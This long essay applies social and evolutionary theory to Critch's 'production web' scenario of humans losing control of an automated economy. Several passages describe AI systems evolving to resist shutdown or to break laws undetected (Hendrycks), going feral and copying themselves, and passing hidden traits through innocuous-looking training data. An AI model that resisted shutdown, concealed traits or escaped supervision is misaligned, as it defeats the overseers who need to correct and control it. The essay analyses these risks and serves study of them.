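The theory holds only under certain conditions, of which Dafoe most stresses the scale of analysis. A researcher who reads an engineering firm's letters sees people with rival ideas and many dead ends, while one who compares centuries sees transport getting faster and buildings getting taller almost everywhere. Dafoe noticed that scholars who study particular cases closely tend to become constructivists, while those who study long periods tend toward determinism. He compared them to people studying water, whose explanations are compatible because wind and thrown stones cause the ripples and the Moon causes the tide.

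Weaker competition should leave societies more room for choice, and Dafoe thinks military competition has weakened in modern times. Distance also leaves more room for choice, as it did for Japan, at least for a time. Choices made before a society has invested in roads or power lines are easier to change than later ones.

The comparison with water makes the two sides look easier to reconcile than they are, because ripples never add up to a tide, whereas small historical events sometimes decide large outcomes. In Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies, the first few buyers determine which technology everyone uses. Dafoe suspects that scholars exaggerate such path dependence and that most technologies won because they were better. If Dafoe is right, constructivists can explain the details and timing of change but rarely its eventual outcome. How often that's true is an empirical question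 that can't be answered by choosing a scale.

Dafoe later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, and by 2025 he directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He said he joined the company partly because much depends on the ideas and character of a few people at pivotal moments, and he could advise them better from inside. This fits his theory if the moment is short and competition leaves those people some freedom to choose. Their character should matter less if rivals are close behind them.

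### Adaptation and replacement call for different remedies

A population can change through adaptation, when its members change, or through replacement, when others take their place. Fujifilm adapted, while machine laundries replaced the imaginary hand laundries. States have both adapted and been replaced. The historian Charles Tilly counted about five hundred independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. The number fell mostly because stronger units absorbed weaker ones. Since 1945 conquest has rarely eliminated a state, so competition between states now works mainly through adaptation. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt technology faster when they fear attack or coercion.

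Critch's production web can arise only if existing companies hand their management over to software or new companies built around software take their customers. If existing companies were too rigid to automate and new ones couldn't raise money, automation would stall.

If companies adapt, the people to reach are the managers and directors who decide to automate. Some may be acting on an exaggerated fear of falling behind, which better evidence could correct. Others might welcome a limit that also bound their rivals, as the Staffordshire pottery owners did when they petitioned for a law. Regulators would know which companies to inspect, and for a while some staff would still remember how to do the work without the software.

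If newcomers replace the old companies, persuading an established firm to keep its human managers would do little except leave more customers for the newcomers. A government would have to restrict which companies can enter the market, for example by licensing only those that a person can shut down, or keep cautious firms alive with public contracts. Banks and investors would matter more than managers, because a newcomer needs money before it has sales. However, established companies tend to use licensing to keep out competitors of every kind.

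Replacement also changes the claim that occupants can be swapped. Marx's mill owner acts like any other owner because the alternative is ruin. Under replacement, owners can act quite differently from one another and a cautious one may never change, so the outcome is the same only because cautious owners go out of business.

### What a filter needs in order to work

First, selection needs variation. Alchian stressed that it can favor only methods that some firm has tried. Critch proposes giving every agent strong preferences against the marginalization of humans. If every company had them, competition would have no reckless companies to favor. But one reckless company could be enough if it could grow, so a preference that 95 percent of companies share might only delay marginalization.

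Success also has to carry over from one period to the next. Rivals copy a routine slowly and badly when it consists of habits that employees can't describe. Companies that run on software could copy a routine exactly and overnight, so profitable routines would spread much faster than in the industries Nelson and Winter described. Exact copying would also produce fewer of the lucky accidents that Alchian described.

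The process also takes time. If an automated newcomer has 1 percent of a market and its sales grow by 20 percent a year relative to its rivals', it will have half the market after about 25 years. With an advantage of only 5 percent, that would take about 94 years, and laws and technology would probably change long before then. The size of such advantages in real industries has to be measured.

Finally, the criterion for survival has to stay the same for long enough. In Alchian's example, moving the gas rescues drivers who had been stranded. The criterion also changes in Critch's story. At first a company has to please human customers to survive, but once the automated companies trade only among themselves, it has to please other machines. A long record of serving people well would then not help predict how the survivors will behave.

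In his thesis, Dafoe placed the natural environment above military and economic competition as a further filter, since a society can defeat all its rivals and still ruin the land it lives on. That filter would not protect people from the production web, because its companies can operate without farmland and oxygen.

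## Cultural evolution: practices that spread without anyone intending it

In Alchian's account, industries change because some firms fail. A practice can also spread without anyone failing, if people copy it from one another. Theorists of cultural evolution study both processes, including cases where a practice becomes dominant although no one wanted it to.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson supplied much of the field's mathematics in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). In their dual inheritance theory, people inherit both genes and culture, which consists of the skills, beliefs and habits they learn from parents, teachers, friends and strangers. The two can work against each other. People who spend their twenties in training tend to have fewer children, but they are also more likely to get jobs where others imitate them. A preference for small families can therefore spread even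 though people who hold it have fewer descendants.

Copying changes how common a practice is, on average, only if the copying is biased. Suppose 60 percent of the shops in a town take cards. A new shopkeeper who copies a randomly chosen neighbor has a 60 percent chance of taking cards, so on average the share stays the same. But many people copy whoever is most successful. Many also conform, which in this theory means adopting the majority's practice more often than its share alone would predict. A conforming shopkeeper might have a 75 percent chance of taking cards. Both habits save newcomers from having to work everything out alone, but they can also spread useless practices.

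### Selection and transmission

In 1970 George Price, an American chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, found a way to split any change in a population's average into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls them selection and transmission. For a practice that firms either use or don't use, the equation is:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

- z is 1 for a firm that uses the practice and 0 for one that doesn't. Its average, z̄, is the share of the industry using the practice, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over a year.
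- w is a firm's fitness, here its growth over the year: 1.05 for a firm that grows by 5 percent, 1 for a firm that stays the same size. The average is w̄.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and use, which is positive if firms that use the practice grow faster. This is selection.
- E(w × Δz) is the average change inside firms, with fast-growing firms counting for more. This is transmission, and it covers every firm that takes up the practice or drops it.

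Suppose 10 percent of an industry uses a practice, and those firms grow by 5 percent a year while the rest stay the same size. If no firm adopts or drops the practice, selection raises its share from 10 percent to 10.45 percent in the first year. The practice takes about 90 years to reach 90 percent of the industry, or about 11 years if the firms using it grow by 50 percent a year.

Now suppose that each year 2 percent of the firms without the practice adopt it because their managers have heard good things about it. In the first year this adds 1.8 percentage points to the share of firms using it, four times as much as selection does, and the practice reaches 90 percent of firms in about 46 years instead of 90 years. But if 6 percent of the firms using it give it up each year and no other firms adopt it, the practice slowly dies out, even though it helps every firm that keeps it.

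The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict anything, as Gardner stresses. It is useful because people who use it have to specify which kind of change they mean. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers who each learned from five singers of the previous generation. In three versions of the simulation, the songs became simpler over twenty generations. In one, singers with simple songs attracted more pupils. In another, pupils chose teachers at random but forgot surprising notes and filled the gaps with obvious ones. In the last, singers with elaborate songs attracted more pupils, but the songs still became simpler because the forgetting outweighed the pupils' preference.

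Someone who had only the songs couldn't tell these histories apart. Likewise, a rising share of automated companies could come from replacement or from adaptation. The share could rise even if automated companies grew more slowly than the others, as long as enough of the others automated. To find out which process was at work, researchers would have to follow individual companies and record how fast they grow and when they automate.

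### Honest scientists and worsening methods

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) presents what is probably the clearest model of a harmful practice spreading without anyone intending it. Journals mostly publish positive results, meaning results that support a hypothesis, and universities hire and promote partly by counting publications. Smaldino and McElreath examine how these incentives affect research methods if every scientist is honest and nobody changes methods to get ahead.

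Their simulated field has 100 labs, and one in ten of the new hypotheses they test is true. In the main version, every lab detects 80 percent of the true ones. The labs differ in effort, e, which runs from 1 to 100. A lab's chance of starting a study at each step is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e), so careful labs finish fewer studies. Its chance of mistaking a false hypothesis for a true one is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2e), so careful labs also make fewer false discoveries. Each step of the simulation goes like this:

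1. Labs run their studies and publish the positive results.
2. The program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest.
3. It picks ten at random again, and the one with the best publication record founds a new lab with the same methods. Once in a hundred times, the new lab's effort differs a little from its parent's.

These formulas imply the following for a lab that tests only new hypotheses.

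| Effort | Studies per 100 steps | Chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is false | Publications | True findings among them | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 8.0 | 88% |

All labs in the model started with an effort level of 75. Over a million steps, effort fell toward the minimum, and false findings came to dominate the literature. Careless labs also published slightly more true findings, because effort in this model doesn't affect a lab's ability to detect them, but readers could no longer tell which findings were true.

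Smaldino and McElreath then tried to stop the decline by having labs repeat one another's studies. Even when half of all studies were repeats, and a lab whose finding failed lost 100 times what it had gained from the publication, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. With enough checking, the average careful lab did better than the average careless one. But a few careless labs were never caught, and those had the longest publication lists. The most successful of ten labs founded each new one, so these careless labs had the most successors.

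In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023), Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues rebuilt the model from its published description. The main result held, but they found a coding error in the version where labs could evolve to do more replications. With the error fixed, labs did almost nothing but replications for a period, because the simulated journals accepted any replication, however sloppy. Once effort had fallen far enough, careless new research brought greater rewards and the labs went back to it. Smaldino and McElreath published a correction the same year and kept their conclusions.

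No lab lasts long in this simulation, so the labs are replaced thousands of times while the trend continues. The simulated scientists are already perfectly honest, so more honesty would not help, but changing what the field rewards can. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, found that false discoveries fell when funders drew lots among proposals that met a standard of rigor, especially if journals also published negative results. Labs may also have a better way to get positive results, which is to choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let labs spend time on theory to do this, and high effort then evolved even without replication.

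Evidence from real science supports the model only weakly. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies published between 1960 and 2011, mostly in the social and behavioral sciences. On average, a study had a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve in five decades, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had drawn attention to the problem in 1962. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would scientists knowingly running small studies to publish more, and Smaldino and McElreath think both probably contribute.

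The trend has also reversed in at least one field. Chris Fraley and colleagues reported in 2022 that samples in social and personality psychology journals grew between 2011 and 2019, after well-known findings had failed to replicate and reformers had campaigned for better methods. The simulated scientists can't respond in this way because they have no information about what is happening to their field.

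### Can competition between groups help?

Careful research benefits a field but puts the lab that does it at a disadvantage. Boyd and Richerson thought such practices could spread by cultural group selection, in which groups that have a practice outgrow or replace groups that don't. For example, two villages might each have 100 people, with 80 sharing food with neighbors in need in the first and 20 in the second. Sharers have less food for themselves, so people in each village are slightly less likely to imitate them. A generation later, the first village has grown to 120 people, of whom 94 share, and the second has shrunk to 98, of whom 18 share. The proportion of sharers has fallen in each village but risen from 50 percent to 51 percent overall.

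Researchers disagree about how much human cooperation came from selection between groups, though they agree on the mathematics. Price's equation can divide selection into a part between groups and a part within them, and Gardner notes that biologists can describe the same genetic change as selection for helping relatives. Selection between groups requires groups to stay different from one another, and migration and copying between neighbors reduce those differences. Supporters answer that conformity keeps groups distinct. Adrian Bell, Richerson and McElreath estimated in 2009 that neighboring societies differ roughly ten times as much in culture as in genes. Critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker reply that societies don't copy themselves as organisms do, and that self-interest, reputation and deliberate planning explain most of what group selection is supposed to explain.

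The process also seems to be slow. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that a practice would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread through the extinction of rival groups. Companies come and go much faster, so group selection is more plausible among them, and it could favor a company whose employees help one another. But it can't protect people from a practice that harms all of humanity, because it requires competing groups and there is only one humanity.

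### People choose and design their practices

One objection to this account is that people change practices for reasons, as when an engineer changes a design, whereas genetic mutations are random. Boyd and Richerson allowed for this with what they called guided variation, in which people improve on what they have learned and pass on the improved version. In Price's equation, these improvements belong to the transmission term.

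Nettle thinks this answer concedes most of the comparison with genes. If transmission produces most of the result, psychology explains it and selection adds little. In some experiments, each participant passes a story or a rhythm to the next person in line. Selection can't occur because everyone has exactly one successor, yet orderly patterns appear within a few rounds. Nettle also points out that two colleagues who revise a theory by email keep influencing each other, so neither is the other's ancestor and nobody can count their cultural offspring. Managers and their consultants influence each other in much the same way when they develop a plan.

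But guided change can still be agent-agnostic. Nettle's forgetful singers all simplify their songs, so replacing some of them with other singers would not change the result. The same is true of deliberate choices that almost anyone in the job would make, like those of Weber's officials. The objection counts against Critch only where different people would choose differently.

### Wild animals or livestock?

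Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied evolutionary reasoning to AI. Selection requires variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, because there are many of them, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt some more than others.

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, then asked which traits would spread. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. An AI that is harder to switch off will also stay in use longer. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread them at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. If some developers build AI that cares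 about people, he expects less scrupulous systems to outcompete it.

His historical evidence is that developers moved from programs with rules people could read, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that perform better but are hard to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the resulting systems are selfish.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet the same three conditions, yet dogs became tame because breeders killed aggressive ones or kept them from mating. They argue that what matters is who controls reproduction. At present, people decide which AI systems to release, copy and abandon, and they will try to weed out the deceitful ones. Competition also doesn't always make a technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for customers, because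 passengers cared about crashes and regulators imposed standards. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI can be dangerous, because an army could breed it to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI that "went feral," copying itself and competing without human supervision, would be a grave threat.

They are right that the three conditions don't imply selfishness. But the universities in Smaldino and McElreath's argument are breeders too. They decide whose methods get passed on and end up with false findings that none of them wants, because they can count publications much more easily than detect errors. Dog breeders made a similar mistake with pugs, choosing flat faces and getting animals that struggle to breathe. Breeding works well when breeders can see the trait that matters and lose something if they get it wrong. Airlines are in that position because crashes are public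 and kill their customers. A company whose AI quietly misleads a regulator might profit from it while other people bear the harm.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. They warned that current trends might soon produce AI that can evolve. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Maarten Boudry welcomed the distinction but thought the danger was further off.

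In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong, because testers see only how a system behaves and can miss rare, catastrophic failures. They added that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, though they agreed that this ability did not evolve. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that breeders chose animals by their visible traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That's true, but a fault in a widely used AI model can appear everywhere at once, whereas a bad-tempered dog usually harms one person at a time.

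Both sides would restrict AI that can replicate by itself, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing it. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would first need a measurable test of when a system becomes able to evolve.

Critch's production web could arise without feral AI, however. Even if every company in it bred its software to obey the company, the market would still select among the companies. Boudry and Friederich's argument therefore answers Hendrycks better than it answers Critch.

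### Copying among language models

Language models now learn partly from text that other models wrote, so researchers have begun to study them with the methods of cultural evolution. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2025), Jérémy Perez and colleagues had models pass a text down a chain, each one rewriting what it received. Features such as tone and length drifted toward typical values that depended on the model and the task, and drifted more strongly when the instructions left more freedom. As in Nettle's second simulation, the texts changed in a consistent direction without any selection.

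Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes added selection in a study posted in December 2024. Their agents could give money to one another, and the recipient got twice what the giver gave up. After each generation the richer half survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous over the generations, while groups running on GPT-4o did not. The game and selection rules were identical, so here the outcome depended on which model the agents ran on. Groups of models can also settle on shared conventions without anyone planning them.

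A 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues is more troubling for efforts to breed AI safely. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, named the owl as its favorite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect appeared when the two models had the same starting point and generally vanished when they didn't. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, and someone checking this experiment's training data for unwanted traits would have seen only numbers.

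## Individualists and theorists of agency: people reproduce structures and can change them

A model of cultural evolution can show a practice spreading without including anyone's reasons for adopting it. Methodological individualists would call such an explanation incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, they want individual actions explained in turn by what is in people's minds.

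John Watkins, a student of the philosopher Karl Popper, stated the demand in *Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1957). He allowed "half-way" explanations that connect one large-scale fact to another, such as inflation to full employment. But he thought we reach a "rock-bottom" explanation only when we deduce the outcome from people's dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations with one another. The people can be anonymous and typical, as Weber's officials are. The philosopher Leon Goldstein, whom Van Bouwel quotes, had objected in 1956 that it doesn't matter who the people are when their institutions change. Watkins could agree with that, but he could not accept Goldstein's further hope of finding laws of social change that leave people out.

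Watkins knew that society often defeats people's plans, but he insisted that, apart from physical obstacles, what stands in their way is other people, with their habits, inertia, loyalties and rivalries. He concluded that people could alter any social tendency if they wanted to and had the right information. If he was right, the people who carry out a process can control it.

That conclusion omits the hardest case, in which every mill owner in Marx's example wants the price-cutting to stop and understands exactly how it works, but still cuts prices because the others will. The owners could stop it together, but Watkins's condition covers only what they want and know, not whether they can trust one another.

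### Tellers and banks

In *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, Lukes (1968) accepted that society consists of people but denied that only facts about individuals can explain it. He borrowed an example in which a Martian sees a man behind iron bars mark a piece of paper. The Martian understands the scene on learning that the man is a bank teller approving a withdrawal, and there can't be a bank teller without a bank.

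Individualists who explain events only by traits that don't depend on any particular institution, such as aggression or the desire for esteem, therefore lose most of the explanations that historians and sociologists give. If they mention tellers, voters and shareholders, then banks, elections and companies are already part of the explanation, and refusing to name those institutions would be what Lukes called "a futile linguistic purism."

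Wood (1989), in *Rational Choice Marxism*, made a similar complaint about Marxists who start from individuals with different "assets." A feudal lord's assets include his power over peasants, which depends on other lords and on a state. Owning capital also doesn't explain why a capitalist has to keep accumulating more, since he could sell up and retire. The pressure to reinvest comes from his rivals.

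A chapter in *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism* replies that individualist social scientists have always used social concepts freely, but reject the idea that people are puppets of historical laws. This version of individualism is easier to accept, but it conflicts little with Critch, except that, like Weber, it requires explanations to say who acts at each step and why.

### Competitive pressure in Coleman's diagram

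The American sociologist James Coleman put this demand into a diagram, which Little (2012) describes in *Explanatory Autonomy and Coleman's Boat*. Its top two corners stand for society and its bottom two for individuals. One arrow runs down from a social condition to a person's situation, another runs across to the person's action, and a third runs up to a social outcome. In Coleman's example, improved social conditions lead to frustration, frustration to aggression, and aggression to revolution. Coleman did not accept a fourth arrow across the top, from improved conditions straight to revolution, as a separate causal route.

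Paul Christiano similarly asked Critch, in their exchange about the production web, what an automated chief executive that served its owners would decide as its company stopped benefiting people. Critch's answer fits the diagram.

1. Social condition: automated companies make deals quickly, and slower ones lose business to them.
2. Individual situation: the directors of a slow company realize that their regular check-ins with the automated chief executive are holding it back.
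3. Individual action: they tell it to go ahead without them, even though it warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely.
4. Social outcome: one more company runs with little supervision, and business speeds up a little more. The next board then faces a stronger version of the same condition.

This also makes it easier to see why people would give up control to software, because the directors keep their seats and give up only a meeting each time.

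Each arrow is a place to intervene. Long-term contracts could keep customers from leaving a slow company, and a law could require the check-ins. The directors could also agree among themselves to keep them, although Critch notes that antitrust law may be an obstacle. Christiano doubted that a company would have to give up much to stay responsive to its owners. If he is right, the directors have little reason to cancel the check-ins. The disagreement is then partly about how much business a supervised company loses, which is easy to overlook when people speak only of "competitive pressure."

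Daniel Little agrees that every social cause depends on what people do, but thinks a good explanation need not trace the cause through their actions each time. The philosophers Christian List and Kai Spiekermann later argued that individualism and holism can be reconciled along related lines. Little also finds Coleman's individuals too simple, because they have only interests, beliefs and a rule for deciding. Real directors might keep the meetings because they consider supervision their duty.

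### When an effect explains its cause

A functional explanation accounts for something by its effects. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, an essay in the London Review of Books, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster complained that Marxists explain crime, schooling and mental illness by their stabilizing influence on capitalism. They say, for instance, that crime supplies scapegoats and that schools turn children into docile workers. But even if schools do have this effect, that alone doesn't explain why they exist. Either somebody founded them for that purpose, in which case the explanation is an ordinary one by intention, or there has to be a mechanism through which the effect helps to maintain the schools.

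Elster listed the conditions elsewhere, and an invented case can illustrate them. Suppose some grocers charge double the wholesale price because their parents did.

- The rule has an effect, which is high profits.
- The effect benefits the grocers.
- They did not adopt the rule to bring it about.
- They don't realize that the rule causes it.
- The profits keep the rule in use, because these grocers open more shops and teach the rule to new managers.

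The benefit explains nothing unless the last condition holds. Elster thought that most functional explanations in social science fail to show that it does, but he accepted that it can hold when firms compete.

He also objected that Marxists could explain any government policy in this way. They could say that a law that hurt particular capitalists served the capitalist class, and that one that hurt the whole class served capitalism in the long run. The Factory Act of 1864, for example, imposed costs on the pottery owners first and benefited them later, so feedback would have counted against the law before the benefits arrived. Only someone who foresaw the benefits could have accepted the costs for their sake, so anyone who explains a law by its long-run benefits needs evidence that somebody was planning ahead.

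The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). On his reading, Marx held that an economy has the property relations it does because they promote the growth of its productive power. Cohen thought this could explain the property relations even if nobody yet knew how the benefit produced them. Similarly, one could correctly say that giraffes developed long necks because long necks help them feed, without describing how this happened. The evidence would come from comparing similar cases with and without the benefit. Roemer points out in *Analytical Marxism* (1986) that Cohen and Elster agreed that mechanisms of historical change should rest on the rational behavior of individuals. They disagreed about whether an event counts as explained before anyone understands the mechanism.

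Cohen was right that evidence for a functional explanation can come before the mechanism. But many naturalists before Darwin saw how well animals suited their surroundings and credited a designer, and more examples of this fit would not have corrected them. Alan Ryan reported in *Can Marxism be rescued?*, also in the London Review of Books, that Cohen still thought Marx had explained social change functionally but now agreed with Elster that such explanations were indefensible.

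The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe had described a suitable mechanism in 1968. When something disturbs a condition that people want to keep steady, they respond by doing more of an activity that restores it. He drew on the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski's account of fishermen in the Trobriand Islands, who used magic when they fished in the open sea but not in the safe lagoon. Danger made them anxious and the ritual calmed them, which gave them a reason to repeat it.

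Other activities might have calmed them just as well. In the seminar notes *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2004), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright explains that in such cases the consequence explains which means are possible, but not necessarily which one people use. Critch reasons similarly in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where it doesn't matter whether automated rivals replace the banks or the banks automate themselves, as long as software ends up managing money.

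Critch's control loop meets Elster's demand where companies compete for customers, because automation makes companies grow and their growth spreads automation. Wright's notes distinguish this from a board that automates because it expects to lose sales otherwise. Elster would also accept that explanation, which is intentional because the board acts on an effect it anticipates.

The loop is less reliable for governments, because a country with strict rules may lose business without disappearing. For the rules to change, its ministers have to notice the loss, blame the rules and care enough to change them. At the end of Critch's story, the companies use up the oxygen and humans go extinct. Extinction is a side effect that doesn't help the companies grow, so no loop explains it, and Critch has to show separately that growth would cause it.

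### Giddens: structures exist only as people use them

Elster wanted to explain structures through individuals. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens thought it was a mistake to treat the two as separate. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), he defined structure as the rules and resources that people draw on when they act. Structure exists only in their practices and memories. Someone who asks for a train ticket in English, for example, also unintentionally helps keep the language in use. Giddens called this the duality of structure, because people both use and reproduce a structure when they act.

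He rejected functional explanation but accepted that causal loops exist. Poor children may go to bad schools, find badly paid jobs and raise their own children in poverty, without anyone intending it. If officials discover this loop and improve the schools, their knowledge becomes one of the causes of what happens next. Unlike a thermostat, people in a social process can sometimes study how they work and decide to work differently.

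Giddens's theory suggests looking for the people whose routines keep a harmful process going, such as the directors who cancel check-ins and the buyers who prefer automated suppliers, and showing them the combined effect of their decisions. They have agency in Giddens's sense because they could have decided otherwise. But directors who hear that competition makes automation inevitable have another reason to automate before their rivals do, so a persuasive account of the production web might help create it.

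### Archer: structure comes first in time

The British sociologist Margaret Archer accused Giddens of "central conflation," or merging structure and action so closely that nobody can study how one affects the other. She thought individualists made the mistake of reducing structure to people, and structuralists that of reducing people to structure. Giddens avoided both mistakes, but in her view he could not explain why some structures change quickly while others resist change for decades.

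In *Realist Social Theory* (1995), Archer separated structure and agency by time. People are born into structures that earlier generations left behind, and these affect what they want and what they are able to do. Their actions then change the structures or preserve them for later generations.

One of her examples was the literacy campaign in Cuba under Fidel Castro, in which people who could read taught those who could not. Suppose each reader teaches one person a year. If 10 percent of the population can read at the start, the share doubles each year to 20, 40 and then 80 percent, and everyone can read in the fourth year. If 40 percent can read at the start, it takes two years. People may want the change equally in both cases, but past schooling determines how long it takes.

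Watkins could answer that illiteracy is just a fact about many individuals who can't read. That seems right, but teaching them to read would still take just as long. His claim that people can alter any tendency they want to leaves out how long the change takes. If companies had dismissed everyone who could run a power station without software, even a unanimous decision to restore human control couldn't take effect until new operators had learned the job from the few who remembered it, or had worked it out themselves.

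Archer's approach therefore implies that early action is more valuable for someone who wants to stop a harmful process. It also directs attention to people who gain from the existing structure, since they usually have the motive and the means to defend it, like the landowners in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

### Sewell: how structures can change from within

William Sewell, whose 1992 article criticized the picture of structures as girders, kept Giddens's idea of duality but found his definition of structure as "rules and resources" too vague. Sewell divided structure into schemas, the procedures people know how to apply, and resources, which include objects, skills and knowledge. Schemas and resources help to sustain each other. For example, people learn what wage labor is partly by working in a factory, and the building works as a factory because they know what wage labor is.

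Sewell gave five reasons why this arrangement can change without an outside shock.

- People belong to many structures at once, such as a family, a trade and a church, which work in different ways.
- They can apply a schema they learned in one setting to another.
- They can't be sure what resources an action will bring them, even when a farmer plants a familiar crop in a new spring.
- They can interpret the same resource in different ways.
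- Structures overlap. A factory serves the owner's pursuit of profit, but it also brings together workers who may organize.

The campaign for factory laws illustrates the transfer of a schema. In 1830 Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land steward who opposed slavery in the colonies, published a letter describing child labor in the mills around Bradford as "Yorkshire slavery." Many of his readers already thought slavery was wrong, and he asked them to apply the same judgment to their own county. The letter helped start the movement for a ten-hour day.

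But Sewell thought some structures were harder to change than others. He considered capitalism unusually durable because people can treat almost anything as a commodity. Buying and selling continue as firms, products and technologies come and go, and he thought this constant turnover strengthened the structure. His view is close to Critch's claim that the process continues when the agents in it are replaced, and it supports Critch more than anything in Giddens or Archer does.

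Sewell's theory suggests that reformers should look for a rule people already accept elsewhere. For example, they might ask the directors of an automated company to meet the standards that bind trustees of other people's money. Such a campaign would still need people with some power over the company. Giddens thought subordinates always have some, because their superiors depend on them, and Sewell's mill workers could organize because the factory had brought them together. A fully automated factory would neither depend on workers nor bring them together, so this kind of agency would be easier to use before automation than after.

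## Can a process explain an outcome without naming agents?

Suppose the production web had come about and someone asked why people lost control of the economy. The answer "Competitive pressure pushed them out" names no company, director or machine. Elster and Coleman would call it incomplete until someone had traced the pressure through people's decisions. Some philosophers think such an answer can be complete, and that adding names might even make it worse.

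Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, wrote in 1895 that social facts are caused by earlier social facts and not by what is in the minds of individuals. Two years later he attributed differences in suicide rates between religious communities to how closely each community bound its members together. Full biographies of everyone who had died would not have revealed this, because the evidence came from comparing communities.

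According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, hardly anyone now thinks that societies have powers that override those of their members. The main dispute is between individualists, who want to replace every social explanation with one about individuals, and moderate holists, who want to keep both kinds. A narrower dispute, which became prominent in the 1980s, is about explanations that connect one social fact to another, such as "the depression caused the war." Individualists accept such explanations only with an account of the individuals involved, such as what the depression led people to believe and do.

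### When a social fact is the cause

In *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, List and Spiekermann (2013) tried to reconcile the two sides. They agree with individualists that people's attitudes and behavior fix all the social facts, a relation philosophers call supervenience. A football club, for example, can't turn into a golf club unless some of its members change what they believe or do.

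Agreeing to this seems to leave holists unable to say that groups cause anything. If the members' actions make the club what it is, and are also enough to produce everything the club does, the club itself adds nothing as a cause. This is the exclusion argument, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim made famous in the debate about mind and brain. If the activity of someone's brain cells is enough to raise her arm, her intention to raise it seems to play no part.

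List and Spiekermann answer that a cause has to make a difference to its effect, which involves two conditions:

- Positive: if the cause is present, the effect occurs.
- Negative: if the cause is absent, the effect doesn't occur.

Both conditions must hold in situations much like the actual one. Suppose a committee of 100 rejects a proposal by 60 votes to 40. The fact that exactly these 60 people voted against it meets the positive condition but not the negative one, because if one of them had voted the other way, the proposal would still have failed, by 59 to 41. The fact that a majority voted against it meets both, so that fact is the cause, regardless of which people made up the majority.

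In general, List and Spiekermann think an explanation has to stay at the social level when three conditions hold. First, the situation can be described both socially and in terms of individuals, and the individual facts fix the social ones. Second, different combinations of individuals can make up the same social fact. Third, that fact has the same effect whichever combination makes it up, a property they call microrealization-robustness. The last condition would fail if one member of the committee could veto any proposal. A majority in favor would then pass a proposal only if that member didn't object, so a good explanation would have to mention what that member did.

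They give the example of the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, which ended without a binding agreement. They suggest that it failed at least partly because there were so many parties and no common interest. A somewhat different group of delegates would have faced the same difficulty and probably failed too.

The Paris agreement of 2015 weakens the Copenhagen example, because nearly 200 countries with many of the same conflicts of interest adopted it. One difference was that each country set its own target in Paris, whereas many negotiators in Copenhagen had hoped to agree on binding cuts. Copenhagen may therefore have failed because many parties with conflicting interests were trying to bind one another. That is still a social-level cause, so the comparison doesn't refute List and Spiekermann. But several large countries had also changed leaders by 2015, and we can't tell from two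 summits which difference mattered.

### Applying the test to the production web

In the production web, people lose control of most production. The proposed cause is strong competition, in which slower companies lose business to more automated ones. The positive condition requires that this loss of control occur whoever takes part. Whether replacing a participant would leave the outcome unchanged depends on other facts.

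- If a company that keeps its managers replaces one that automated early, its customers must have an automated supplier to turn to, now or soon.
- If another AI model replaces the one that runs a company, the new model must behave in much the same way once supervision starts to cost money, or else lose its place to one that does.
- If a strict regulator replaces a lax one, companies must be able to move abroad without losing too many of their customers.

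If all this is true, no single company's decision to automate caused the loss of control, in List and Spiekermann's sense of "cause", because people would have lost control even without that decision.

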